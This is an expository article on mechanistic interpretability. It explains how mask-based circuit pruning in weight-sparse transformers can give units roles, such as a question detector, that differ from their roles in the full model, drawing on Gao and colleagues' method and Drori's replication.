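# Why a neuron's role in a pruned circuit can differ from its role in the full model

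## How circuits are cut out of a network and their parts named

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal parts. A common method is to choose one narrow behaviour, switch off most of the network, and examine the few parts that the behaviour still needs. However, a part can look like a question detector in the reduced network without being one in the original. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports such a case in a small language model. With most of the network off, one number inside it went negative on questions and stayed near zero otherwise. In the intact model, the same number, read at the last token of a sentence, did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

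These names are much of what the method produces. A researcher who labels a component "question detector" usually means that it detects questions in the original network, since that is the one people train and run. If the component does this only in the pruned copy, the name describes a role that the researcher created by pruning. Nobody yet knows how often this happens, because the recorded cases are recent and come from small models and selected examples.

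### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It carries one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back. If an entry is 2 in the embedding and the first layer adds −3, the next layer receives −1. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

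Two sorts of layer alternate. An MLP layer works on each token separately and consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of entries in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. An attention layer moves information between tokens, through several heads that run in parallel. From the stream $x_i$ at each token, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between the query at token $i$ and the keys at tokens up to $i$ sets the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one, and the head adds

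$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

to the stream at token $i$. Roughly, query and key settle where the head looks, and the value settles what it brings back. In Python code, for instance, a head whose key is large at opening quotation marks can bring the type of mark forward to the place where the string must close.

Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation layer rescales it. RMSNorm, one common type, divides the vector by its root mean square (learned gains aside):

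$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) therefore come out identical. LayerNorm, the other common type, subtracts the vector's average first. With either type, each entry a layer reads depends on all the other entries.

A unit (many papers write "node") is one number computed inside the network, such as a neuron's output, one channel of a query, key or value, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Some researchers work with much larger pieces, such as whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted 234 to 1,188 of these larger pieces per model, and 229,376 to 350,208 pieces when they used single neurons instead.

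A circuit is a small set of units, with their connections, that produces one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated the model as a graph and a circuit as a subgraph. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A mask defines a circuit by marking each unit as kept (1) or removed (0). With five units, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) keeps the first and the fourth. The pruned model is still the full network, run with every unit outside the circuit switched off.

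### Three ways to switch a unit off

Switching a unit off, or ablating it, means replacing its value with another, and the choice of replacement matters. Li and Janson (2024) describe the usual options in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Here, $a(x)$ denotes the unit's value on input $x$.

| Kind of ablation | Replacement value | A unit with values 1, 2 and 9 on three inputs |
|---|---|---|
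| Zero | $0$ | becomes 0 |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(X)]$, the average over a reference set | becomes 4 |
| Resample | $a(X')$, for a randomly drawn input $X'$ | becomes 1, 2 or 9, at random |

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because 0 is an arbitrary value, and later units may rely on a unit's usual average as a constant offset. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set. If a head always outputs some name, averaging over many names removes which name it was but keeps the fact that it was a name. What gets removed therefore depends on the choice of reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names so that the average would not preserve the fact that one name occurs twice.

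Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output does damage. The replacement deletes information that later layers need, and it can also "spoof" those layers by inserting false information, so that they process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that does the least damage and compared it with the standard replacements on the Mary-and-John task. For the median attention head or MLP block, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The rest of the damage comes from spoofing, so most of the damage from these standard ablations is due to the substituted value rather than the loss of the component.

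The choice of ablation method also affects how whole circuits score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the circuit of Wang and colleagues scored systematically lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation, even though the same heads were kept.

### What a unit responds to and what it causes

A unit's "role" can mean two things. Its input role is which inputs raise or lower its value, and its output role is how that value affects later units and the model's answer. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a feature (a direction in the model's internal space) whose two roles a reader could not guess from each other. The feature is active mainly on text about business and finance, but amplifying it pushes the output towards war. Considering both roles,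 the feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

For each of thousands of features in four language models, the researchers wrote one description from the texts that activate the feature most and others from its effect on the output. They tested whether each description predicted which new sentences would activate the feature, and whether a judge model could use it to pick out text generated with the feature turned up. Descriptions from activating texts did better on the first test and generally worse on the second, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%.

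Parts of a circuit also have input roles and output roles. Calling a unit a "quote detector" is a claim about its input role, or what it responds to, while saying it "suppresses the question mark" is a claim about its output role, or what it affects. A unit's role has changed if either one differs between the pruned model and the full model on the same inputs. Evidence about one role does not settle the other. For example, a unit can respond to exactly the same words as before even though pruning has removed most of the units that took input from it.

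### The pruning method of Gao and colleagues

The method behind the question-detector case comes from OpenAI. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues published it in November 2025 in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which then appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The method has two stages, training an unusual network and then cutting circuits out of it.

The network is weight-sparse, meaning nearly all its weights are zero. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced how many entries they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream. The hope is that this constraint will make the network keep each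 concept in one place instead of spreading it over many neurons.

For the second stage, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, for example whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable that holds a set. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it.

Every unit $i$ gets a parameter $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1. A step function turns it into a decision, $m_i = 1$ (keep) if $\tau_i$ is positive and $m_i = 0$ (remove) if not, and the same decision applies at every token of every prompt. The value passed on to later layers is

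$$\tilde a_i = m_i\, a_i + (1 - m_i)\, \bar a_i ,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's average over the training text. This is mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. Note that $a_i$ is the value the unit takes during the pruned run, computed from inputs that may already differ from the full model's.

The search then adjusts the $\tau_i$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_i m_i ,$$

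in which the task loss is the cross-entropy on the task and the sum counts the units kept. A step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its true gradient is useless for training. Gao and colleagues substitute the slope of a sigmoid, a smoothed step, when they compute gradients, and keep the hard step when they run the model. The weights of the network stay as they were.

After the search, the researchers adjust the number of kept units until the circuit just reaches a target task loss, normally 0.15. A cross-entropy of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the correct token ($e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$). The pruned models' probabilities are often badly calibrated, so the researchers also fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, though they note that "it's unclear whether this is principled to do in general". They tune the search's settings over 256 pruning runs for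 each pair of model and task, and the results are poor at first but much better towards the end.

Look again at what enters the loss: the error of the final answer, and a count. Nothing in it depends on whether a kept unit behaves as it did before. A unit could double its value, flip its sign or respond to different words, and the loss would be the same as long as the answer came out right. A penalty such as

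$$\sum_i m_i \left(\tilde a_i - a_i^{\text{full}}\right)^2 ,$$

where $a_i^{\text{full}}$ is the unit's value in the full model on the same input, would discourage this. The method has no such term.

Other pruning methods tie the circuit somewhat more closely to the full model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) removes connections instead of units and minimises the distance between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) adapts the mask search of Gao and colleagues to image classifiers. It trains the circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, because training on the correct labels rewards a circuit for fixing the model's mistakes. Both methods constrain the circuit's output but not its intermediate values.

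This does not show that roles change. The weights are fixed, so a neuron with only a few inputs will compute much the same thing as before if those inputs survive pruning. Whether they survive has to be measured, because nothing in the search favors masks that preserve them.

### How the string-closing circuit got its names

The method's best-known circuit is for closing strings. A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

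The circuit that closes a quotation works in two steps. First, two neurons in the first MLP layer use the embedding of the opening quotation mark to write to two channels of the residual stream. One channel, which Gao and colleagues call a "quote detector", is positive at both types of mark. The other, which they call a "quote type classifier", is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Then a head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the final token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark, where the detector is active, and copies the classifier's sign to the final token. A positive sign raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative sign raises the logit of the single one.

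The names come from reading activations (the units' values) on example prompts, together with the weights that connect the units. Gao and colleagues then checked their descriptions by replacing activations by hand. They did this for three tasks in two models, chosen for apparent simplicity, and spent roughly one researcher-day per circuit. They also removed by hand some units that the search had kept for no visible reason. The name "quote detector" mostly describes the channel's input role. Its output role is to serve as a key, and the two roles fit together well here, which is much of why the circuit is convincing.

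It is also a favourable case because the two neurons sit in the first MLP layer, with only the embeddings and one attention layer before them, so pruning can disturb little upstream. For deeper units, it matters a great deal whether the activations come from running the full model or the pruned one. When Drori rebuilt the method and described his own circuits, he took the activations from the pruned model.

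Gao and colleagues tested one simplification of the string circuit, treating the query as constant, in the full network. They replaced the query with a constant and ran the model on its general training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy), compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, but not exact.

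### Smaller circuits, and two tests

The method is attractive because it can produce circuits small enough for a person to read, such as one with nine connections. Gao and colleagues pruned a weight-sparse model and an ordinary dense model of similar overall quality to the same task loss, and the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation than a dense one of comparable ability.

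The 16-fold figure counts connections, which are few everywhere in a weight-sparse network. In Zhang's image classifiers, circuits in models with 70% and 90% of their weights removed had about one-third and one-ninth as many weights as circuits in the dense model, but slightly more units. This result may not apply to Gao and colleagues' networks, which were trained to be sparse, because Zhang pruned a dense network after training. Drori counted units in models trained to be sparse and found smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker advantage on the third.

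Gao and colleagues use two tests to show that their circuits are real. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), written for a general audience, they call a circuit *sufficient* if it still does the task when the rest of the model is removed, and *necessary* if deleting it makes the model fail. Their circuits pass both tests, since the task loss stays low when everything else is mean-ablated, and the model does very badly on the task when only the circuit is ablated.

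The sufficiency test is weaker than it sounds because the search optimises for low task loss in the pruned model, so any circuit it returns will pass. The informative result is how small the circuit can be, which depends on how freely the search may repurpose the units it keeps.

Necessity is a more independent test, since the loss has no term for what happens when the circuit is deleted. Passing it shows that the full model uses these units for something the task requires, but not what that is, or even that it has much to do with this task in particular. Li and Subramani ran a version of this test on five ordinary language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, with circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. Ablating a task's own circuit generally lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size. But ablating a different task's circuit lowered it almost as much, with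 an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one way of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. Circuits of single neurons, which are closer to the units of Gao and colleagues, were specific to their tasks, but they varied a lot from example to example. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

The strongest evidence in Gao and colleagues' paper is a prediction about the full model. Another of their circuits determines whether a Python list should close with one bracket or two. They interpret the model as averaging an "open bracket detector" over all the preceding text and treating the average as nesting depth. If so, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close with one bracket where it needs two. The unpruned model makes this mistake as the value of the depth channel falls. Naming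 part of the circuit thus led to a correct and rather surprising prediction about the original network, which would be hard to explain if the channel did something else there.

That check covers one circuit and is not part of the two standard tests. Those tests measure only answers, and so does the usual definition of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. A name such as "question detector" requires faithfulness in a stricter sense, in which the circuit also reaches its answers the way the full model does. Checking this for a single unit means comparing its value in the pruned run with its value in the full run, which takes only two passes over the same prompt.

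## The same unit recorded before and after pruning

Drori made this comparison in a post on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, as part of a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. He mostly replicated the results of Gao and colleagues. He also built a circuit viewer that can show a unit's activations in either the pruned model or the full one, and for some units the two displays differ.

### Small models and three tasks

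Drori's models have two layers, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly used eight. He trained each on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. Three of the models are weight-sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, and in the sparsest only one weight in 500 is nonzero. He compares them with a dense model that has 1.4 million weights. He trained the sparse models alongside "bridges", extra maps that translate between a sparse model's activations and a dense model's. He didn't end up using the bridges, and he expects that models trained without them would give essentially the same results.

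He pruned for three tasks:

| Task | Sample prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun matching | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he", matching the name |
| Simplified indirect object | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him", matching the first name |
| Question marks | "why do you want that key" | "?" and not "." |

The pronoun task uses ten names, five male and five female. The indirect-object task is a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, with a pronoun in place of the repeated name. For the question task, Drori took short sentences from the training stories and kept only those for which the dense model predicted the right mark with high confidence. In the indirect-object and question tasks, the loss compares only the two candidate tokens. A circuit therefore does well if it makes "him" likelier than "her", even if it assigns both a much lower probability than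 some other word.

The mask search follows Gao and colleagues closely, except that Drori used zero ablation in place of mean ablation.

### Three units, twice each

The post gives three examples of units whose activations differ between the two models.

| Unit | Circuit | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1651, layer 0 | Indirect object | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
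| 244, attention output, layer 1 | Indirect object | At the final token, positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male | At the final token, no dependence on the first name |
| 1455, MLP output, layer 1 | Question marks | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last token, no prediction of whether the sentence is a question |

Unit 1651 is the weakest of the three cases, although it looks the most dramatic because it seems to turn from a detector of female names into a detector of male ones. Suppose, using invented numbers that fit Drori's description, that its value is 1 on male names and 0 on female names in the full model, and 0 on male names and −1 on female names in the pruned model. Male names score one higher than female names in both models. A later unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs therefore gets the same information about gender from either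 version, and needs only a different offset to use it.

Pruning lowers the unit's value only on names. Drori notes that the unit stays very close to zero on all other words in both models, so whatever was pruned must have raised it on male and female names alike. In the invented numbers, the names that get the same value as a word like "beach" are female in the full model and male in the pruned model. The unit's input role has therefore changed, but in a limited way, and the label "separates male from female names" would be right in both models. Drori does not report what this unit does to later units in either model, so the example gives no evidence about its output role.

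Unit 244 is a more serious case, partly because its behaviour in the pruned model can be explained so convincingly, step by step. Drori's walk-through of the pruned indirect-object circuit describes an attention output that behaves the same way. The head that writes it has one value unit that is negative on male names and another that contributes positively for female ones. The head's keys shrink in magnitude with position in the prompt, so it attends mostly to the start, where the first name is, and the second name has little effect. The output is therefore positive after "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" and negative after "when leo went to the shop, mia urged". A positive value lowers the logit of "him", and a negative value raises it.

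In the full model, unit 244 has the same weights, but its value at the final token does not depend on the first name, so it does not have the same input role in this task. The weight from the unit to the "him" logit is fixed, so a positive value presumably still lowers that logit, but the unit cannot lower it for Rita and raise it for Leo. Its values at earlier tokens cannot help either, because layer 1 is the last layer and no later attention layer can bring them forward. Drori concludes that the unit cannot be playing the same functional role, which follows if its value really is independent of the name. He deduces this from the unit's values and does not report switching the unit off in the full model to see what happens to the answer.

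The same reasoning applies to unit 1455, the question detector from the previous section. Drori writes that the circuit uses it to suppress the "?" logit. Since the unit is negative on questions, its weight to that logit is presumably negative too, so a negative value raises "?" where a question mark belongs. In the full model, the unit's value at the end of the sentence carries no such signal. Only the final normalisation and the step to the logits come after the unit, so no later layer could make the value more useful. This is perhaps the most informative of the three examples, because its prompts are varied sentences from real training text, while the indirect-object prompts all follow one template.

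Drori reports what units 244 and 1455 respond to in the pruned model, but for the full model he reports only what they do not respond to. The post says that pruned circuits "repurpose" nodes in all three examples, but it describes both an old and a new purpose only for unit 1651.

The other reservation is that Drori bases "does not predict" on a display of activations on prompts and gives no statistic. A unit's value in the full model is a sum of many contributions, and the one that tracks questions could still be there, hidden by others that vary more. If questions lowered the unit by 0.1 on average while everything else moved it by 2 in either direction, the effect would not be visible in the display, but the unit would still raise "?" very slightly on questions, on average. Comparing the unit's mean value on a few hundred questions with its mean on a few hundred other sentences would settle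 this. If a small effect turned up, "question detector" would still be a poor name for the unit in the full model, but it would be wrong to say that the unit plays no part.

### An attention head without queries or keys

Drori's remaining example is a whole attention head. In one of his circuits for the pronoun task, the attention units all come from head 7 in layer 1. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, as one would expect of a head that helps choose between "he" and "she". In the pruned model, it attends equally to all tokens.

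The circuit has kept some of the head's value units and none of its query or key units. With every query and key at zero, the match between any two tokens is zero as well, and the softmax that turns matches into attention weights gives each of the $i$ tokens so far the same share:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{0}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i} e^{0}} = \frac{1}{i}$$

The head now outputs a plain average of the values. This average is useful, though it normally wouldn't be, because the value units that the search kept all fire strongly on names and very weakly on anything else. In "when leo ran to the beach," six of the seven values (counting the comma's) are close to zero, so the last token receives about one-seventh of the value at "leo". That is smaller than what the full model's head would bring back through the same value units, but it has the same sign, which determines whether the model chooses "he" or "she".

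The pruned model picks out the name because it kept only value units that respond to names, while the full model does so by attending to the name. Drori writes that the pruned circuit's mechanism "was not available to the original model". He does not explain why, but it is probably because the full head has other value units, which carry information about other words, so averaging over the whole prompt would include that information too.

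The head behaves differently in the two models, but the value units inside it may not. They may respond to names in both, in which case labels such as "male-name unit" would carry over to the full model, though the description of the head still would not. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would conclude that the head averages over the text, and might predict that a long enough prompt will dilute the name until the model gets the pronoun wrong. Gao and colleagues made a similar prediction for their bracket circuit and found it correct in the unpruned model. For Drori's head, the prediction should fail, or at least come true for a different reason, because in the full model the head attends to the name and so does not lose it among the other words. Drori did not run this test.

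In his walk-through of a pronoun circuit, he mentions in passing another oddity of this type. Some MLP outputs in layer 1 remain in the circuit although nothing upstream of them does. Their inputs never vary, so their values are constant in the pruned model, whatever these units respond to in the full model.

### Zero ablation gives smaller circuits

Drori found the circuits in all of these examples with zero ablation, instead of the mean ablation used in the work he was replicating. He switched because zero ablation produced much smaller circuits at the same task loss in all but one comparison. For pronoun matching, the circuit had roughly 10 units with zero ablation and 100 with mean ablation, which is a lot for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. In hindsight, he thinks that mean ablation "may have given more faithful circuits".

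The result surprised a commenter under the post, who reported that they had generally found the opposite. The commenter writes of "our experiments" with the two kinds of ablation and so appears to belong to the original team. They also called the demonstration that units and attention patterns behave differently in the two models "very crisp". Nobody has explained the disagreement about circuit size. Drori's models are shallower than the original ones and were trained on stories rather than code, and either difference might be responsible.

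Gao and colleagues make an argument that bears on how much this weakens the examples as evidence about the original method. They concede that mean ablation can push a network into combinations of values that never occur when it runs normally, but argue that this should harm performance "much more often than it helps". If so, a circuit that works despite this disturbance is, if anything, better than its measured performance suggests.

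This is surely right for units removed at random. But the mask search keeps whichever combination gives a low loss with few units, so if even one disturbance in a thousand helps, the search could easily find it. Drori's result fits this concern rather well. Zero is the cruder replacement, so one would expect a circuit to need more units with it, but the circuit needed fewer.

Mean ablation would probably lead to fewer role changes, because a circuit of 100 units keeps more of each unit's usual inputs than a circuit of 10, and the missing inputs are held at their averages. It would not rule such changes out. In the attention example, a mean-ablated circuit that also dropped all the head's queries and keys would fix each of them at its average, so every pair of tokens would match equally well and the attention would again be uniform. Similarly, if unit 1651 lost an input that is high on names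 and low elsewhere, replacing that input with its average over all text would not restore the part specific to names. Only an experiment can show whether the search would choose such circuits under mean ablation, and Drori did not repeat his comparison that way.

### How often it happens

The comparison is strong because the unit, its incoming and outgoing weights, and the prompts are all the same. The only difference is whether the rest of the network is running, so a different training run or a different set of sentences can't explain the disagreement. One clear example is enough to show that a unit's role *can* change under pruning, and Drori has about three.

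These three examples don't establish how often pruning changes a unit's role. Drori does not say how he chose the units or how many others he examined whose activations matched, so the three might be the only ones in his circuits or they might be typical. His other evidence against the pruning method, from a nonsense task and 100 repeated searches, concerns whole circuits and does not count role changes either. Two-layer models also provide limited evidence about deeper ones. In a deeper network, pruning can disturb more layers before a late unit, which might make role changes more common, but this is a guess.

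No one seems to have replicated the comparison since, or measured how often a unit's role changes after pruning. Some later work addresses closely related questions in different ways.

Another commenter on Drori's post reported "seeing similar things" with parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weight matrices into many simple pieces and identifies which of them a given prediction needs. The commenter suggested that, with enough parts to choose from, one can switch off important parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing either alone changes the logit, but removing both does not, so a test that removes everything outside the circuit at once would class both as irrelevant. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) apply the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million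 parameters. They guard against this problem by requiring the output to be preserved when the supposedly irrelevant pieces are removed in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage.

Braun and colleagues also compare the circuits that result with and without this requirement, for instance when the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". Without it, they find that the circuits often look interpretable and contain far fewer pieces, but they judge these circuits "mechanistically unfaithful". This matches the pattern in Drori's post, but in a larger dense model and with a different kind of part. The judgment is based on the circuits' failure to survive adversarial removal, not on a record of what any one piece responds to before and after pruning, so it makes role changes more plausible without adding an example of one.

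Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, measured a change of output role in GPT-2, an ordinary dense model. After removing 30% of its MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude, Faumi examined the Mary-and-John circuit of Wang and colleagues. All 26 heads were still there, but the contributions of the "name movers", the heads that normally promote the correct name, had changed sign. The model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, far worse than guessing between the two. So removing neurons elsewhere can reverse an untouched head's effect on the answer. Unlike in Drori's case, the pruning did not involve searching for a mask that preserved the task, so wrong answers revealed the change. A mask search keeps the answers right, so accuracy would not reveal a similar change.

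Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights in one of Drori's sparse models and in his dense model, without pruning out a circuit. For each weight, they set it to zero, collected the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. By their strictest standard, the rule held for 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in the sparse model, compared with 1.5% in the dense model.

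This does not contradict Drori, who says his results count against the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on weight-sparse training itself. If anything, it suggests that some parts of these networks have stable, describable roles in the full model, which a researcher could find by studying that model directly. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim never compare a part's role in the full model with its role in a pruned one, so their percentages don't show how often the two differ.

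The missing count would not be hard to get, at least for Drori's models. His code is public, and the viewer already has both sets of activations. The smallest pronoun circuits have only about ten units, so one person could compare every unit in an afternoon.

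## How removing some units changes what the others respond to

Three units in Drori's small models respond to different things before and after pruning, although their weights don't change. A unit's value depends on its inputs as well as its weights, and pruning turns most of those inputs into constants. Algebra shows when this only shifts a unit's threshold and when it makes the unit respond to something new.

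### The change in one unit's input

Before any nonlinear step, a unit computes a weighted sum of the units it reads from:

$$z(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x)$$

Here, $a_i(x)$ is the value of input unit $i$ on text $x$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is a fixed bias. Pruning splits the inputs into a kept set $K$ and a removed set $R$. Each removed input becomes a constant $c_i$, which is 0 under zero ablation and the input's average under mean ablation. The kept inputs may change as well, because pruning also affects the units that they read from. If $\tilde a_i(x)$ denotes their new values, the sum changes by

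$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{i \in R} w_i\,\bigl(c_i - a_i(x)\bigr) + \sum_{i \in K} w_i\,\bigl(\tilde a_i(x) - a_i(x)\bigr)$$

The first part comes from the unit's own missing inputs, and the second comes from changes further back in the network.

If $\Delta(x)$ is the same for every text, only the unit's threshold has moved. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves that fixing a unit at a constant $c$ is exactly equivalent to removing it and changing the next layer's bias from $b$ to $b + cw$. In this sense, a pruned model is a different network, with the same surviving weights but different biases.

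This equivalence holds only when the next step is a plain weighted sum, which isn't always true in a transformer. Gao and colleagues place their masks straight after each normalisation, after the nonlinear step in each MLP, on the queries, keys and values, and on each layer's output just before it joins the residual stream. When the mask is on a layer's output, a normalisation comes before the next weighted sum, so the constant doesn't simply become part of a bias.

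If $\Delta(x)$ varies from text to text, the unit can start to respond to something else. Take two texts $x$ and $y$, and suppose for the moment that the kept inputs are unchanged. The unit now separates the two texts by

$$\tilde z(x) - \tilde z(y) = z(x) - z(y) - \sum_{i \in R} w_i\,\bigl(a_i(x) - a_i(y)\bigr)$$

The constants $c_i$ have dropped out, so for a given set of removed inputs, the unit separates the same texts by the same margin under zero ablation and mean ablation, at least before any nonlinear step or normalisation. Mean ablation sets a more sensible threshold, but it can't restore a distinction that the removed inputs supplied or hide again one that they had hidden.

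How much the removed inputs vary does matter. When a removed input is fixed at its average value, the resulting error in $z$ has mean zero and mean square $w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a_i)$. Asiaee derives the same quantity, summed over all the outputs that the unit feeds, as the distortion that remains after replacing a unit with its average. Removing many weak inputs can therefore cause as much error as removing one strong one. If a unit loses 100 independent inputs, each with weight 0.1 and variance 1, each adds 0.01 to the mean square error, for a total of 1, the same as a single input with weight 1 and variance 1. The total is larger if the inputs rise and fall together and smaller if they offset one another.

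Weight-sparse networks have fewer connections for pruning to remove. In the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues, the four central components have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. Pruning removes more from the circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections, of which the circuit uses only a handful. Losing connections could change a component's role, but these counts don't show that it did. The bracket circuit led to a correct prediction about the unpruned model, so the lost connections can't have mattered much there.

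### A moved threshold

The numbers in this example and the next two are made up. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, $g$ and $n$, each with weight 1. The input $g$ is −1 on female names and 0 on everything else, while $n$ is 1 on any name and 0 on other words.

| | Male name | Female name | Other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $g$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Input $n$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit in the full model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
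| Unit with $n$ set to 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Unit with $n$ set to its average, 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Removing one input is enough to reproduce the pattern of unit 1651 in Drori's models. The gap between male and female names is 1 in all three cases, which follows from the algebra.

Mean ablation hardly helps here. If one word in ten is a name, $n$ averages only 0.1 over all text, so male names still get the same value as other words. Replacing $n$ with either constant shifts the value by the same amount for every name, but by a different amount for other words.

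The choice of constant does matter when a nonlinear step follows, such as ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero. With a ReLU added, the unit in the full model still outputs 1 on male names and 0 on female names. If $n$ is set to zero, the unit outputs 0 on both, so the contrast is lost. If $n$ is set to 0.1, it outputs 0.1 on male names, 0 on female names and 0.1 on other words, so a tenth of the contrast remains. Gao and colleagues use a smoother function, GELU, which turns −1 into about −0.16 and 1 into about 0.84. With GELU, setting $n$ to zero shrinks the contrast from 0.84 to 0.16.

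A mask search tends to remove a unit that no longer responds differently to different task inputs, because keeping it doesn't help the circuit do the task. The units in a finished circuit whose roles have changed are therefore mostly ones that are still useful for the task, so their new roles are easy to mistake for their original ones.

### A lost cancellation

A shift preserves the distinction a unit already made, but pruning can also create a new one. Let $f(x)$ be 1 on questions and 0 on other sentences, and suppose that one path carries $+f$ to a unit while another carries $-f$. In the full model, the two cancel, so the unit's value is 0 on every sentence. If pruning cuts the negative path, the unit becomes a question detector, with value 1 on questions and 0 on other sentences.

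Mean ablation still leaves a gap of 1 between questions and other sentences. If half the sentences are questions, the negative path's average is −0.5, so the unit's value is 0.5 on questions and −0.5 on other sentences.

A network can compute something and then cancel most of it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case in a four-layer language model. An attention head in the first layer writes to the residual stream, and two layers later, six of the eight heads write roughly the opposite, which removes about 90% of what the first head wrote. This probably makes room for other signals, because the stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has units writing to it.

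To check that the later heads were reacting to the early one, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from what those six heads use to compute their values. They then measured how much of the output $b$ was present in the stream $a$ with the ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 when all of it is there. Normally the ratio was 0.12 after the erasing layer. With the path blocked, it was 0.91. A circuit that kept the early head and lost this path would therefore pass on a signal that later layers barely receive in the full model.

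This does not quite show that such a circuit would contain a new detector. The study covers one head in one model, and it measures what stays in the stream rather than what later units do with it. The early head is also unusual in that, in four test prompts, feeding it unrelated text left its apparent contribution to the answer about the same, so part of what the later heads erase is probably constant. Leaving that constant in the stream would shift thresholds, as in the example with names, but would not give any unit a new distinction to respond to.

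### Rescaling by the normalisation layers

Normalisation makes entries of the stream depend on each other even when they have no weights in common, because it divides each entry by the size of the whole vector. Suppose the component of the stream that favours the right answer is 2, in a vector of size 10. After normalisation, the next layer receives 0.2. Suppose pruning then removes most of the units that write this component, so that it falls to 0.5 and the whole vector shrinks to size 1. The next layer now receives 0.5, which is two and a half times as much as in the full model, even though the component itself is only a quarter as large.

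Every component of the stream is divided by the same number, so a larger contribution from one component shrinks all the others, and removing one enlarges the rest. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this a "zero-sum dynamic" in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

A later unit that switches on only above 0.3 would be off in the full model and on in the pruned one. But if the divisor changes by the same factor on every text, rescaling with RMSNorm can't reverse the sign of a component or make it differ between two texts where it was the same.

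The divisor can depend on the text. Suppose the component is 2 on every sentence, while the whole vector has size 10 on questions and 5 on other sentences. After division, the next layer receives 0.2 on questions and 0.4 on other sentences, so it can respond differently to questions even though the original component never varies. Pruning can remove this difference by making the vector the same size on both kinds of sentence, or create a new difference by making equal sizes unequal.

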